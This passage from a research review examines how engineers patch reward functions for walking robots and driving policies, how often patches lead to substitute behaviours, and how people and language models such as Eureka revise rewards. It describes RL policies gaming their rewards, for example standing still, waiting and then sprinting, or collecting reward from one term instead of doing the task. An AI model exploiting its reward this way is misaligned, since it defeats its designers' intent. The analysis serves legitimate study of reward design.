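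The oldest well-known cases involve bonuses rather than penalties. One is the simulated cyclist that rode in a loop. Another is a soccer-playing program that was rewarded for touching the ball and reportedly learned to stay beside it and touch it repeatedly. In both cases the added term made the unwanted behaviour worthwhile, as in displacement. Ng and colleagues traced several such bugs to added rewards that were not potential-based. These cases show that one badly chosen term can create a fault, but they provide little evidence about what happens over a series of patches.

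### Cassie: a steadier pelvis and a robot that stood still

Cassie is a two-legged robot about a metre tall, with most of its weight in the pelvis. Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, first trained it in simulation to imitate motions recorded from an older, hand-tuned controller. The policy could step in place on the real robot, but the pelvis shook. The simulator had predicted this motion correctly, but it did not model the wear that shaking would cause to the hardware. The shaking was present from the start, and the paper does not explain why imitation produced it.

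For the next round, Xie and colleagues used a new reward:

reward = 0.5 × exp(−ω²) + 0.5 × (reward for matching the commanded velocity)

Here ω is the speed at which the pelvis rotates. This formula replaced the imitation reward. Continuing to train the old policy on the new reward, with a commanded velocity of zero, taught the robot to stand still.

Standing still scores highest under this formula, because the pelvis does not rotate and the robot's velocity is exactly zero. Stepping in place always moves the pelvis a little, so it scores lower. This fits displacement better than over-penalization, because the change made a new unwanted behaviour the best one. Reducing the weight on pelvis rotation would not have helped, since nothing in the new reward favoured stepping.

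Even so, this result is weak evidence for the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, which assumes that the old objective stays in place, because Xie and colleagues had removed theirs. Standing is also not very similar to shaky stepping. Shaking the pelvis from side to side without rotating it would have been a closer substitute that the formula does not penalize, but they do not report this.

### How anchoring brought the steps back

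Xie and colleagues solved the problem by tying the new policy to samples of the old one. They ran the old policy with random noise added to its actions. At each moment they recorded the robot's state and the action the policy would have taken without the noise. The noise pushes the robot slightly off its usual cycle of movement, so the samples also include examples of how to return to it. A small network trained to copy the policy from 600 of these samples scored 394 in simulation, about the same as the original policy, while one trained on samples collected without noise scored 66.

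They then trained a new policy to maximize

expected total reward − w × (average squared difference between its actions and the recorded ones)

Each update used 3,000 recorded samples and 3,000 new samples from trial and error. The second term is in effect a penalty for abandoning the old gait. A policy that stands still now incurs this penalty, because its actions differ greatly from those recorded mid-step. With this change, Cassie stepped in place again with a much steadier pelvis, both in simulation and on hardware. The method also worked for walking, and a policy that combined several speeds reached 1.14 metres per second on a treadmill.

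Anchoring makes training search for the behaviour closest to the old one that also does well on the new reward. This is almost the definition of a nearest unblocked strategy, but here the engineers wanted one because Cassie's original gait was nearly right. In Arbital's story, the AI's original plan is terrible, so a slightly different plan is terrible too.

Xie and colleagues objected to the more common practice of making small additions to an existing reward and training further, because it leads to "ever-more cumbersome reward functions" and can change the robot's behaviour in unexpected ways. With anchoring, the samples preserve everything the robot already does well, so each new reward only has to describe the desired change. Xie and colleagues did not compare anchoring with the simplest alternative, keeping the imitation reward and adding a term for a steady pelvis. That might also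 have stopped Cassie from standing still.

The policies still moved noisily, so the team next trained one solely to reduce joint acceleration while keeping it close to the previous policy. It made softer and quieter contact with the ground. The team's word "still" suggests unmasking, because it implies that the noise was there before the pelvis stopped shaking. For another policy, they added a new requirement by penalizing foot lifts of less than 20 centimetres, because the earlier gaits reached only about 10. The robot then lifted its feet to 20 centimetres and could recover after stepping on boards placed in its way.

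Xie and colleagues report no new fault from either change. The real robot's steps were still more unequal in length than the simulated robot's. The researchers could not find the cause and left the problem alone because the robot walked reliably.

### Digit: five ways to stop hopping

Van Marum and colleagues started with a list of reward terms from earlier studies and added more as they watched what each intermediate policy did. The single-contact bonus was one of five changes that could each, alongside just the three original terms for velocity and orientation, turn Digit's hopping into walking. The others were a reward for keeping the body at a steady height, a clock signal that prescribes when each foot should swing, a reward for switching foot contacts, and a different amount of random exploration during training.

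Five changes each fixed the same fault, which is evidence against the stronger form of the substitution claim. If blocking one bad gait always led to a similar one, at least some of these changes should have produced it, and the paper mentions no such gait. It does call the single-contact bonus the most reliable option, so the other four may have failed in some runs.

The last remedy, adjusting the exploration noise, leaves the reward function unchanged, so hopping and walking each earn as many points as before. Training may therefore have got stuck on hopping even though walking scored as well or better. The two gaits may also have scored so similarly that small differences in training decided between them.

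Digit then had to stand as well as walk. Van Marum and colleagues rejected the obvious term, a reward for having both feet on the ground whenever the command is to stand, because a pushed robot often needs to take a step to stay upright, and the term would penalize that step. It would also encourage a robot coming to a halt to put its feet down in the closest position instead of the most stable one. Instead, they gave the contact bonus throughout a standing command, whatever the feet were doing. Most of the other terms already score higher when the robot stands quietly on two feet, so it learned to stand without a term requiring it to. They don't report whether they tried the obvious term first or only foresaw the problem.

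These terms were enough for standing and walking in simulation. Van Marum and colleagues then added eight more for style and for a more stable transfer to hardware:

- body height
- time each foot spends in the air
- foot orientation
- foot position when standing
- arm position
- body acceleration
- change in action from one step to the next
- torque

The air-time term shows how hard these additions are to classify. Each time a foot lands, the robot receives the number of seconds the foot was in the air minus 0.4, so a quick step loses points. Without this term, Digit tended to step too frequently. This could be displacement, since rapid stepping earns the same single-contact bonus as slow stepping. But van Marum and colleagues suspect that training tends to get stuck at those frequencies. They say they do not know whether the style terms make up for a flawed reward or for imperfect training.

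### What pushing the real Digit revealed

In hardware tests, the team pulled Digit with forces of 79 to 214 newtons for 200 to 500 milliseconds as it stood. The controller withstood many of these pulls but failed completely against the strongest backward one. When pulled sideways, it sometimes withstood a stronger pull but failed against a weaker one.

The simulated pushes during training used forces of 200 to 800 newtons, but each lasted only 20 milliseconds. A push changes the robot's momentum by an amount equal to its impulse, which is force multiplied by duration. The strongest training push had an impulse of 16 newton-seconds. The test pushes ranged from about 16 to 107 newton-seconds, so nearly all of them had a larger impulse than any push in training.

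Van Marum and colleagues kept the same reward function but changed the training conditions. The new simulated pushes ranged from 20 to 200 newtons and lasted 200 to 500 milliseconds. The researchers also made each movement command last up to three times as long to reduce drift. The improved controller withstood every pull in the test, and then a stronger one of 258 newtons for half a second. The original failures came from the difference between training and the hardware tests, which no penalty would have fixed directly, though an engineer in the habit of patching could easily have responded by adding another balance term.

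The hardware tests also exposed faults that the team did not fix. When told to walk at 1 metre per second, the first version of the controller walked at 1.13, although it had been slightly too slow in simulation. This version and a rival trained with a clock signal both stomped and used more energy per metre than the manufacturer's controller. Van Marum and colleagues wonder whether the robots were always bracing for a push, which would make the stomping a side effect of training for robustness. They planned to give smaller contact forces more weight in their next reward function, so Digit's sequence of patches had not ended when they published. A hardware failure prevented them from measuring the improved controller's speed and energy use.

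### ANYmal: lunging, waiting and a countdown

Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal to reach a target by a deadline. They explain why they included each reward term, but not the order in which they added the terms.

| Addition | Problem it addresses | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reward period long enough for the robot to stop | Jumping or leaning towards the target at the last moment | Simulator mismatch, since the simulated episode ends there but a real robot has to land |
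| Penalties on joint acceleration, torque, collisions and abrupt actions | Motion that would not transfer to the real robot | Simulator mismatch |
| A penalty on foot acceleration | Hard footfalls that make noise and can damage the robot | New requirement |
| A temporary reward for moving towards the target | Too little reward early in training | None of the five, as it only helps the search |
| A stalling penalty | Waiting and then sprinting | Displacement |

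The waiting is the clearest case of displacement on a walking robot, because the discounted movement penalties made delay worthwhile. Rudin and colleagues added one small term to discourage it and report that no further trick replaced it.

The policy also receives the remaining time as an input, which matters because the best action for a robot five metres from its target depends on whether it has five seconds left or one. Kyle Morgenstein, who works on robot learning at the University of Texas at Austin, told engineers in a webinar that the countdown taught such robots not to throw themselves into the goal area, because it let them pace a steady walk there. Rudin and colleagues instead credit the longer reward period. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiments do not separate them. The countdown probably also made the waiting possible, since a robot could not time a last-minute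 sprint without it.

On the real robot, the operators used the countdown to control speed. They kept the target three metres ahead and held the time constant. A large time value produced a slow, careful gait, and a small one produced a fast gait.

The change of task also removed the need for one common patch. Robots that have to match a velocity often shuffle, because many small steps keep the body moving evenly. Engineers usually respond with an air-time reward. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* gives this reward only while the foot is less than half a metre high, presumably so that the robot cannot collect it by holding a leg up. When Rudin and colleagues rewarded only the final position, the body no longer had to move evenly, and the robot took longer steps without an air-time reward. Changing the objective that caused the shuffling was more effective than penalizing the shuffling.

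One unwanted habit remained in every training run: the robot learned to travel in only one direction relative to its body, and it turned around instead of walking sideways or backwards. The direction varied from run to run. Rudin and colleagues think this happened because training got stuck, and they left the problem for later work.

### Sequences that look like substitution

*The Walking Robot Problem* (Douglas, 2019), a tutorial from the software company MathWorks, builds up a reward for a simulated two-legged robot one term at a time. It comes closest to a case in which each patch leads to another substitute behavior.

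1. A reward for forward velocity makes the robot dive forward and fall.
2. A reward for staying up longer produces a small hop, followed by a fall.
3. A reward for keeping the body at standing height produces a gait that jitters and drags the right leg.
4. A reward for using less motor effort produces a good gait that veers to one side.
5. A reward for staying near a straight line produces a straight walk.

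The hop could be displacement, since it resembles the dive and replaced it as soon as falling was penalised. But Douglas stopped that run early and suspected that longer training might have produced a robot that jumped along like a frog, so the hop may not have been the best behaviour under the new reward. The veering was more likely unmasking, because a robot that falls over almost at once has no chance to veer, and none of the first four rewards favoured going straight. The dragging leg could be either. This is also a teaching example, and a presenter has good reason to choose a sequence in which each problem leads neatly to the next.

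The *Design Notes* for osrbot, a hobby project, describe a shorter sequence in even less detail. According to the notes, the robot first learned to walk in circles because the reward measured forward speed relative to its own body. The author penalized turning and increased an existing penalty on sideways motion. To correct a limp and a weak leg lift, the author also penalized uneven knees, increased the rewards for alternating the legs and lifting the feet, and made the reference gait more pronounced. A robot that pushes harder with one leg tends to turn, so the limp may already have been present when the robot walked in circles. The notes contain no measurements or comparisons between runs, so they are weak evidence about causes.

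Morgenstein gives another reason to be careful with sequences of patches. Large task rewards dominate early training, and small penalties on jerkiness or energy take effect much later. Morgenstein therefore trains for two to five times longer than the reward curve seems to require. An engineer who stops when the total reward levels off may add a penalty for a rough gait that the existing penalties would have smoothed out with more training. This advice is based on experience with several robots, not a controlled test.

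### Robots that become too cautious

Over-penalization is easiest to see in a long series of experiments on DHAV1, a simulated four-legged robot. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had an AI agent run more than 70 experiments in fourteen waves while a human set the general direction. In the first wave, penalties on posture and movement cancelled out most of the reward for following commands, so the agent reduced them. In the seventh wave, it copied four gait terms from another project and set some penalties very high, and the robots collapsed at once in every episode. More moderate penalties in the eighth wave produced robots that crossed rough ground.

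The agent could later raise some of these penalties again. Its best runs used the same weights on body height and orientation as the runs in which the robots collapsed, but a much lighter penalty on contact forces and a stronger reward for following commands. Whether a penalty is too heavy therefore depends on the rest of the reward function.

The same project also shows that a robot can stand still for a different reason, which is that its training method failed to find walking. Under what Khandelwal and Gupta describe as the same reward configuration, one training method produced a walking robot with a reward of about 66 and another produced a standing robot with a reward of about 3. Standing was clearly not the best behaviour, so lightening the penalties would have been the wrong fix. The agent never got the second method to produce a robot that could cross rough terrain, and eventually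 put its effort into the first.

The fourteen waves ended with a stable result. The error in following commanded velocities fell from 0.29 in the eighth wave to 0.263 in the twelfth, and two more waves of changes brought no improvement. But the agent judged its policies mainly by this error and by how often the robot survived an episode, so an ugly gait that followed commands accurately would have passed.

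In a milder case, described in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a real humanoid robot 90 centimetres tall tended to stop in front of stepping stones and narrow beams to avoid falling. Under the reward weights, a robot that stopped while facing the right way still earned about 3 of the roughly 5 points available per step, while a fall would have ended the episode and all future reward. Chen and colleagues added 1.5 points for moving forward at between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. This increased the advantage of moving from about 2 points per step to about 3.5, and the robot learned to cross the obstacles.

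The robot can collect all of the new bonus at a third of the commanded speed. This loophole was intentional, because the robot has to slow down at an obstacle. The original velocity reward remained in place and gave the robot a reason to speed up again afterwards.

Morgenstein sees similar caution in other humanoids, which take many small, unsteady steps to keep their balance. The largest penalty in their training is usually for falling over, so they learn to stay upright above all else.

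### Three faults in one simulated humanoid

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid for 13,500 iterations and described three faults with quite different causes. All the results come from a single training run.

From the start, the robot crept forward whenever the command was to stand. Its velocity reward followed a bell-shaped curve, which is almost flat at the top, so the robot still earned 85% of the maximum while drifting at 0.2 metres per second. Even a slight advantage from drifting, such as easier balance, outweighed the loss. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed during standing commands. Because this penalty is as steep near zero as anywhere else, it fixed the problem on its own, cutting the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. Digit's reward function similarly squares the velocity error during walking but not during standing.

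The next fault appeared after Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation, which seemed unnecessary because it came from the settings for a different robot. Without it, the waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step. The fault was not apparent from the recorded statistics, because this policy earned more reward than the corrected one and fell less often, in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%. Bora eventually gave the robot a commanded waist angle to follow, which served the same purpose as the penalty. This is displacement in reverse, because the old term had been suppressing a fault that nobody knew about. An engineer therefore cannot safely judge a term useless just because the fault it prevents is not visible.

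For the third fault, Bora wanted the robot to lift one leg by following a hand-made reference motion, and tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration. Each change improved the quantity it targeted, but the robot never stood on one leg because the reference motion was impossible. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so it could not have balanced. Once Bora tilted the supporting leg by 20 degrees, playing back the motion was enough to keep the lifted foot off the ground throughout. Because the reference motion was at fault, the seven failed patches are not the strong support for the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument that they appear to be.

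By the counting rule, no number of patches would have been enough, because training could not reach any behaviour that did what Bora wanted. A measurement taken during training also hid the failure. It showed the foot that was meant to lift reaching 61 to 69% of its target height, but random exploration noise was only tipping the foot onto its toe. When Bora ran the policy without the noise, the foot stayed on the ground.

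### When the reward is not the problem

Work on the humanoid Asimov shows how engineers can avoid a sequence of patches by looking for the cause outside the reward. Menlo's *Teaching a humanoid to walk* (2026) describes how the robot shook violently at startup. Menlo's engineers focused on the information that the policy receives instead of adding more reward terms. The real robot reads its motors one after another, so the hip data are 6 to 9 milliseconds old by the time the ankle data arrive. The engineers built these delays into the simulator. They also withheld the robot's exact velocity from the policy, because no sensor on the real robot measures it.

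Menlo's *Reward Design*, part of the robot's documentation, reports that reward changes alone did not make the policy work on hardware, and that it worked only after the engineers had improved the simulated motors, the timing and the sensor inputs. They also raised a penalty on pelvis rotation from 0.05 to 0.08 because Asimov has a narrow stance, and added an air-time reward to discourage shuffling. Neither account shows when the engineers made these reward changes relative to the other improvements.

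### How the sequences compare

Cassie's standing still and ANYmal's waiting are the clearest cases of displacement in these projects. One further change ended each, and neither team reports another substitute. None of the accounts describes a series of closely related bad plans like Arbital's, although the dive and hop in the MathWorks tutorial may be the beginning of one. The lack of such a series is evidence against the prediction of immediate substitution, but it is weakened because most of these teams had a working robot to describe and papers often leave out failed rounds. The sequences also provide almost no evidence about recurrence after widening.

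| Robot | Rounds reported | Cause of each step | Did the sequence end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie (Xie and colleagues) | Four | Shaking pelvis: starting fault. Standing still: displacement. Noisy joints: probably unmasking. Higher steps: new requirement | Yes, on hardware, with uneven steps remaining |
| Digit (van Marum and colleagues) | Four stages | Hopping: starting fault. Standing: new requirement. Style terms: unclear. Falls when pulled: simulator mismatch | Yes for the pull tests, but the team planned a further change against stomping |
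| ANYmal (Rudin and colleagues) | Five additions, order not given | Lunging and rough motion: simulator mismatch. Hard footfalls: new requirement. Slow early learning: search aid. Waiting: displacement | Yes, on hardware, with travel in only one direction remaining |
| MathWorks walker (Douglas) | Four patches | Dive: starting fault. Hop: possibly displacement. Dragging leg: unclear. Veering: probably unmasking | Yes, on flat ground in simulation |
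| Hobby robot (osrbot) | Two | Circling: starting fault. Limp and weak leg lift: unclear | Not stated |
| DHAV1 (Khandelwal and Gupta) | Fourteen waves | Early failures and collapse: over-penalization. Later waves: mostly fine-tuning | Yes, by velocity error in simulation, for one of two training methods |
| Lightbot 0 (Chen and colleagues) | Order not given | Stopping at obstacles: closest to over-penalization | Yes, on hardware |
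| Simulated humanoid (Bora) | One for creeping, two for the waist, seven failed changes for the leg lift | Creeping: starting fault. Jammed waist: removal of a penalty. Leg lift: impossible target | Yes, in simulation, after a correction to the target motion |
| Asimov (Menlo) | Order only partly given | Shaking at startup: simulator mismatch. Narrow stance: new requirement. Shuffling: unclear | The robot walks, and work continues |

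## Studies of people revising reward functions

Published sequences of patches leave out an unknown number of rounds, so researchers have also questioned people who design reward functions and watched them at work. Most of these studies use simulated driving or small computer games instead of walking robots, but the designers go through the same loop of proposing a reward, looking at the behaviour it produces and revising it.

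### What designers of driving rewards reported

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies, and examines ten of them closely. When Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind those ten, eight groups described how they had arrived at their reward function. All eight had used trial and error, starting with a weighted sum and then adjusting the weights or changing the terms until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine groups for the missing details.

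They found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in this literature, perhaps because designers would have caught and fixed any during trial and error. Less visible faults remained. For nine of the ten reward functions, Knox and colleagues could compare the score for crashing halfway to the destination with the score for staying parked. Seven gave the crash the higher score. Each reward function also implies a crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. Even the most cautious of the nine would favour driving with a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where a crash does no harm.)

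This kind of fault affects behaviour mainly when the car cannot drive safely and ought to stop, so a designer who watches the car on ordinary roads may never notice the fault. Patching may even have produced the low crash penalties. A heavy penalty can teach a car that still drives badly not to move at all, and lowering the penalty is an easy way to get it moving. Knox and colleagues discuss this as an objection to their test and suggest starting with a low penalty, then raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

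### How missing rounds bias the record

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) make a similar complaint about robotics in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*. They write that many papers describe the final training set-up but no procedure that would carry over to a new robot or task. This creates a reporting bias, in which published accounts differ systematically from what happened.

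This bias makes immediate substitution look rarer than it is. A team that penalizes six similar bad gaits in turn before its robot walks will probably report only the final gait and the six penalties, and a team that gives up after the sixth will probably publish nothing.

Nobody knows what happened in the missing rounds, though, so they are not evidence for immediate substitution. Khandelwal and Gupta described all fourteen waves of work on their simulated quadruped, and most of the later ones were fine-tuning. If other projects are similar, most unreported rounds adjusted slightly wrong weights, and few produced a new substitute. There is also a smaller bias in the other direction, because strange substitutes make good stories and are therefore more likely to appear in collections of anecdotes.

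Published papers mostly can't show whether new loopholes appear after the range of reachable behaviours widens, because any later failure happens after publication. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial ones, which would widen that range shortly before publication. If the longer run exposed a new loophole, the designers could fix it and publish only the fixed version, leaving the recurrence unreported. But engineers whose old reward keeps working after such a change also have nothing to report, so the lack of reports doesn't show whether recurrence is rare or common.

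### Practitioners observed at work

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Booth and colleagues then studied the practice in a small game called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be free of hunger for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible.

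A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The game's aim is precisely defined, so Booth and colleagues could check every reward function against it.

They ran computational experiments to test whether a reward that works well with one learning method also works well with another. They generated 5,196 reward functions, leaving out those that obviously favoured drinking forever. They trained agents on each one, ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, then changed one setting and ranked them again. To compare whole algorithms, they used 107 rewards written by people, all correct when the food and water are close together. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated.

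| What changed between the two rankings | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm (six pairings of four algorithms) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

The rankings had very little in common. One reward function gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents trained on it spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

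Booth and colleagues conclude that designers can overfit a reward function to the learning algorithm they use during design, so that it fails with others. An engineer who patches a reward until the behaviour looks right has tested it only in combination with the algorithm in use. However, the scores cover all of training, so they mix how fast an agent learns with how well it ends up behaving, and slow learning may account for much of the difference in results between algorithms. Only one reward came out best for two different algorithms. It simply encoded the task, giving 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

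Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for the game. The participants came from four American universities, and more than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. On average, they tried 4.1 different reward functions. Twenty-five submitted a reward that was correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 submitted one that was also correct when the two were in opposite corners.

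One participant's reward function, for example, gave 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 point for being neither. The food is 3 steps from the water in the easiest layout of the smaller grid and 9 steps in the hardest, so the agent's chance of reaching the food before becoming thirsty falls from about 73% to about 39%. In the hardest layout, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The participant said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but still included it in the submitted reward function.

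Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. The layout changed at random with every training run, so someone who trained a handful of agents may have stopped revising the reward function without ever seeing the hard case.

Booth and colleagues counted 15 of 22 participants (68%) as having overfitted their reward to their algorithm or its settings. A participant counted if one of their discarded rewards did better than their final one, by a margin of 20,000 steps out of a million, with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is loose because the margin is small and participants could win a bonus for doing well with their own algorithm but not for doing well with others. The figure is therefore better evidence that rewards depend on the algorithm than that participants chose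 badly. Booth and colleagues also did not classify revisions by whether each one caused the next fault, so the study is little help in judging how often patching one fault leads to another.

### What helps people judge a reward

Designers could avoid some failed rounds if they could recognise a bad reward before training on it. In Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They could watch clips of 12 example behaviours, which they were told a domain expert had ranked from best to worst. In one condition, they also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with that ranking. If there are no ties, the score is

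(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a driving reward that gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. Most people would prefer staying parked. The three outcomes and this policy form six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the human ranking on five pairs and differs on one, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

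Without the score, participants chose the better reward 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Six of the 11 did no better than guessing, while three were always right. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". With the score, participants were right 93% of the time, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. The test favoured the score, because Muslimani and colleagues generated the expert's ranking from the same measure of success that decided which reward was better.

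*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. All 11 saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on the final rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

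These averages cover very few people. The average and spread in the smaller group imply that one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. The score also saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

The score has a more basic limitation for detecting substitutes, because it checks a reward function only against behaviours already recorded. A new substitute may not be in any clip until the next training run produces it, so a reward function can match people's judgements of 12 known behaviours perfectly and still give its highest score to an unknown one.

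Judging the trained behaviour directly avoids this problem but is not fully reliable, especially for style. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two raters agreed closely on whether a policy had completed its task (correlation 0.83) but less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54).

### Assisted Robust Reward Design

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) treats revision as a process that a computer can model and speed up. Its example is a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other vehicles and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, and the designer chooses the weights. A planning program computes a good trajectory for those weights, without trial-and-error learning, so bad driving usually indicates a problem with the weights.

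He and Dragan describe ordinary reward design as a loop:

1. The designer picks a few road situations, called environments, and finds weights that make the car drive well in all of them.
2. Testing turns up a new environment in which those weights produce bad driving.
3. The designer adds it to the set and revises the weights to suit the whole set.
4. Testing continues, and may turn up another failure even after the car is on the road.

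In this loop, a revision need not cause the next failure. The old weights would already have produced bad driving in the new environment, but nobody had tested them there. This is closer to unmasking than to displacement, although the fault is revealed by a new test rather than by the removal of a larger fault. Displacement can also occur if weights revised for a new environment make the driving worse in an old one. Requiring the weights to work in every environment in the set guards against this.

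He and Dragan's central idea is that the computer should not take the designer's weights literally. It should treat them as evidence about what the designer wants, an approach that comes from an earlier method called inverse reward design. Suppose the designer's true aim corresponds to some unknown weights w\*. The method assumes that the probability of the designer writing down weights w after looking at a set of environments is proportional to

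exp(β × total true reward of the driving that w produces in those environments)

The constant β sets how careful the designer is. A careful designer nearly always picks weights that lead to good driving in the environments they have looked at, but the formula doesn't cover driving elsewhere. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible aim, given the weights chosen. If no cone has yet stood in the car's way, for example, an aim that gives cones great importance and one that nearly ignores them explain the designer's choice about equally well, so both remain likely.

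The computer then looks for the environment that would best tell the remaining aims apart. Its value for an environment is

uncertainty about the aim now − expected uncertainty after the designer has set weights for that environment

If only two aims remain and they are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. An environment where both aims call for the same driving leaves that uncertainty unchanged, but one with a cone in the left lane could remove it, because the designer's new weights would show how much cones matter. The current weights also tend to fail in these more informative environments, although the method never searches for failures directly. The exact calculation is intractable, so He and Dragan represent the possible aims with 500 samples and compare 64 candidate environments at a time. Each proposal takes about four minutes.

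They first tested this on simulated designers whose true aim was hidden from the method. Over nine rounds, they compared the method's choice of environments with random choice and with choosing the most crowded roads. They scored each method by how much true reward the car lost in 500 new environments, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible driving. The information-seeking method did better than both alternatives, and better than using the designer's latest weights. Crowding was a poor guide to hidden faults. In one case, the car crashed on a fairly empty road with two other vehicles.

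This test favoured the method, because the simulated designers chose their weights using the same kind of formula that the method assumes. Real designers may not follow it. The Hungry Thirsty participants, for instance, often submitted rewards that failed in layouts they could have tried.

### Fourteen experts and seven violations

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own university. They had ten minutes to get used to the features, then designed rewards over four consecutive rounds, using each of the three ways of choosing the next environment. The researchers could not look up the experts' true aims, so they counted seven kinds of violation. The criteria for these violations were not in the experts' reward functions, but each corresponds roughly to one of the six features.

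| Violation | Closest feature in the reward |
|---|---|
| Driving above the speed limit | Difference from a target speed |
| Driving too slowly or backing up | Difference from a target speed |
| Steering or accelerating uncomfortably hard | Control effort |
| Hitting another vehicle | Closeness to other vehicles |
| Hitting a traffic cone | Closeness to cones |
| Leaving the road | Distance beyond the road's edge |
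| Entering the wrong lane while merging | Distance from the centre of the target lane |

Rewards designed with the information-seeking method led to the fewest violations on average in new environments. He and Dragan plot the violations by round but give no numbers, and in the text they report only how the methods ranked. This ranking does not show that violations fell in every round, or that four rounds were enough for any method's results to stabilize.

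The evidence is also limited, even though 14 experts took part. He and Dragan report 36 reward designs, from four rounds, three methods and three random starting points. If that is the total for all the experts, each method had only three designs per round. The study also counts violations at every time step, so a car that spends five steps in the wrong lane scores worse than one that hits another vehicle for a single step. In the workshop version, He and Dragan (2020) used 11 features and acted as the designers themselves, without knowing which method had proposed each environment. The information-seeking method did best there too.

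### Near misses that broke no rule

The experts also watched and rated how the car drove under their own rewards in each proposed environment. Some of the drives they rated worst violated none of the seven criteria, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating also passes every criterion. Conversely, braking hard counts as a violation even when there is an accident ahead. He and Dragan argue that searching for environments with many violations, which they say is common in industry, would overlook subtle failures like the near misses.

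No penalty for collisions had pushed the car into a near miss, although a near miss resembles a nearest unblocked strategy in being about as similar to a collision as a drive can be without breaking the rule. The reward contained a gradual penalty for closeness, and the car presumably passed so near because a wider path would have lost more on other features, such as speed or lane position, than it gained on closeness. The direct remedy is to give closeness more weight, just as the robot that hops only a little lower needs a heavier penalty. He and Dragan chose these drives because they were rated highly as failures, so the drives do not show how common near misses were.

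If an engineer used the seven criteria as the only penalties, passing another car with almost no room to spare would carry no penalty and would often be the fastest way into the left lane. The violation count would fall to zero and the patching would appear complete, but the experts would still rate the driving as bad.

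## Reward functions written and revised by language models

The experts in He and Dragan's study were watching the car, so they could fault a near miss that broke no written rule. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to do much of the work of revising reward functions. In most of these systems, nobody watches the robot between rounds of revision, and the system uses a score to choose which reward functions to keep.

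### One round of Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the system that many later ones extend or compete with. Each round has five steps:

1. The language model, GPT-4, receives a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each candidate that runs without errors.
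3. A separate score, which the benchmark's designers fixed in advance, grades every trained policy. For tasks with two robot hands, it only records whether the policy succeeded.
4. The program keeps the candidate whose policy scored highest. It also writes a summary that lists the score and the value of each reward term at several points in training.
5. GPT-4 receives that candidate and its summary, and writes 16 revised versions for the next round.

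A search lasts five rounds and can test up to 80 reward functions, while the people in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four in an hour. Each candidate gets its own training run, unlike in systems where a language model adds penalties while a single policy is still learning.

The summary lists each reward term separately because an overall score doesn't show which term is causing the problem. If the overall score stays low while one term keeps rising, the policy may be collecting reward from that term instead of doing the task.

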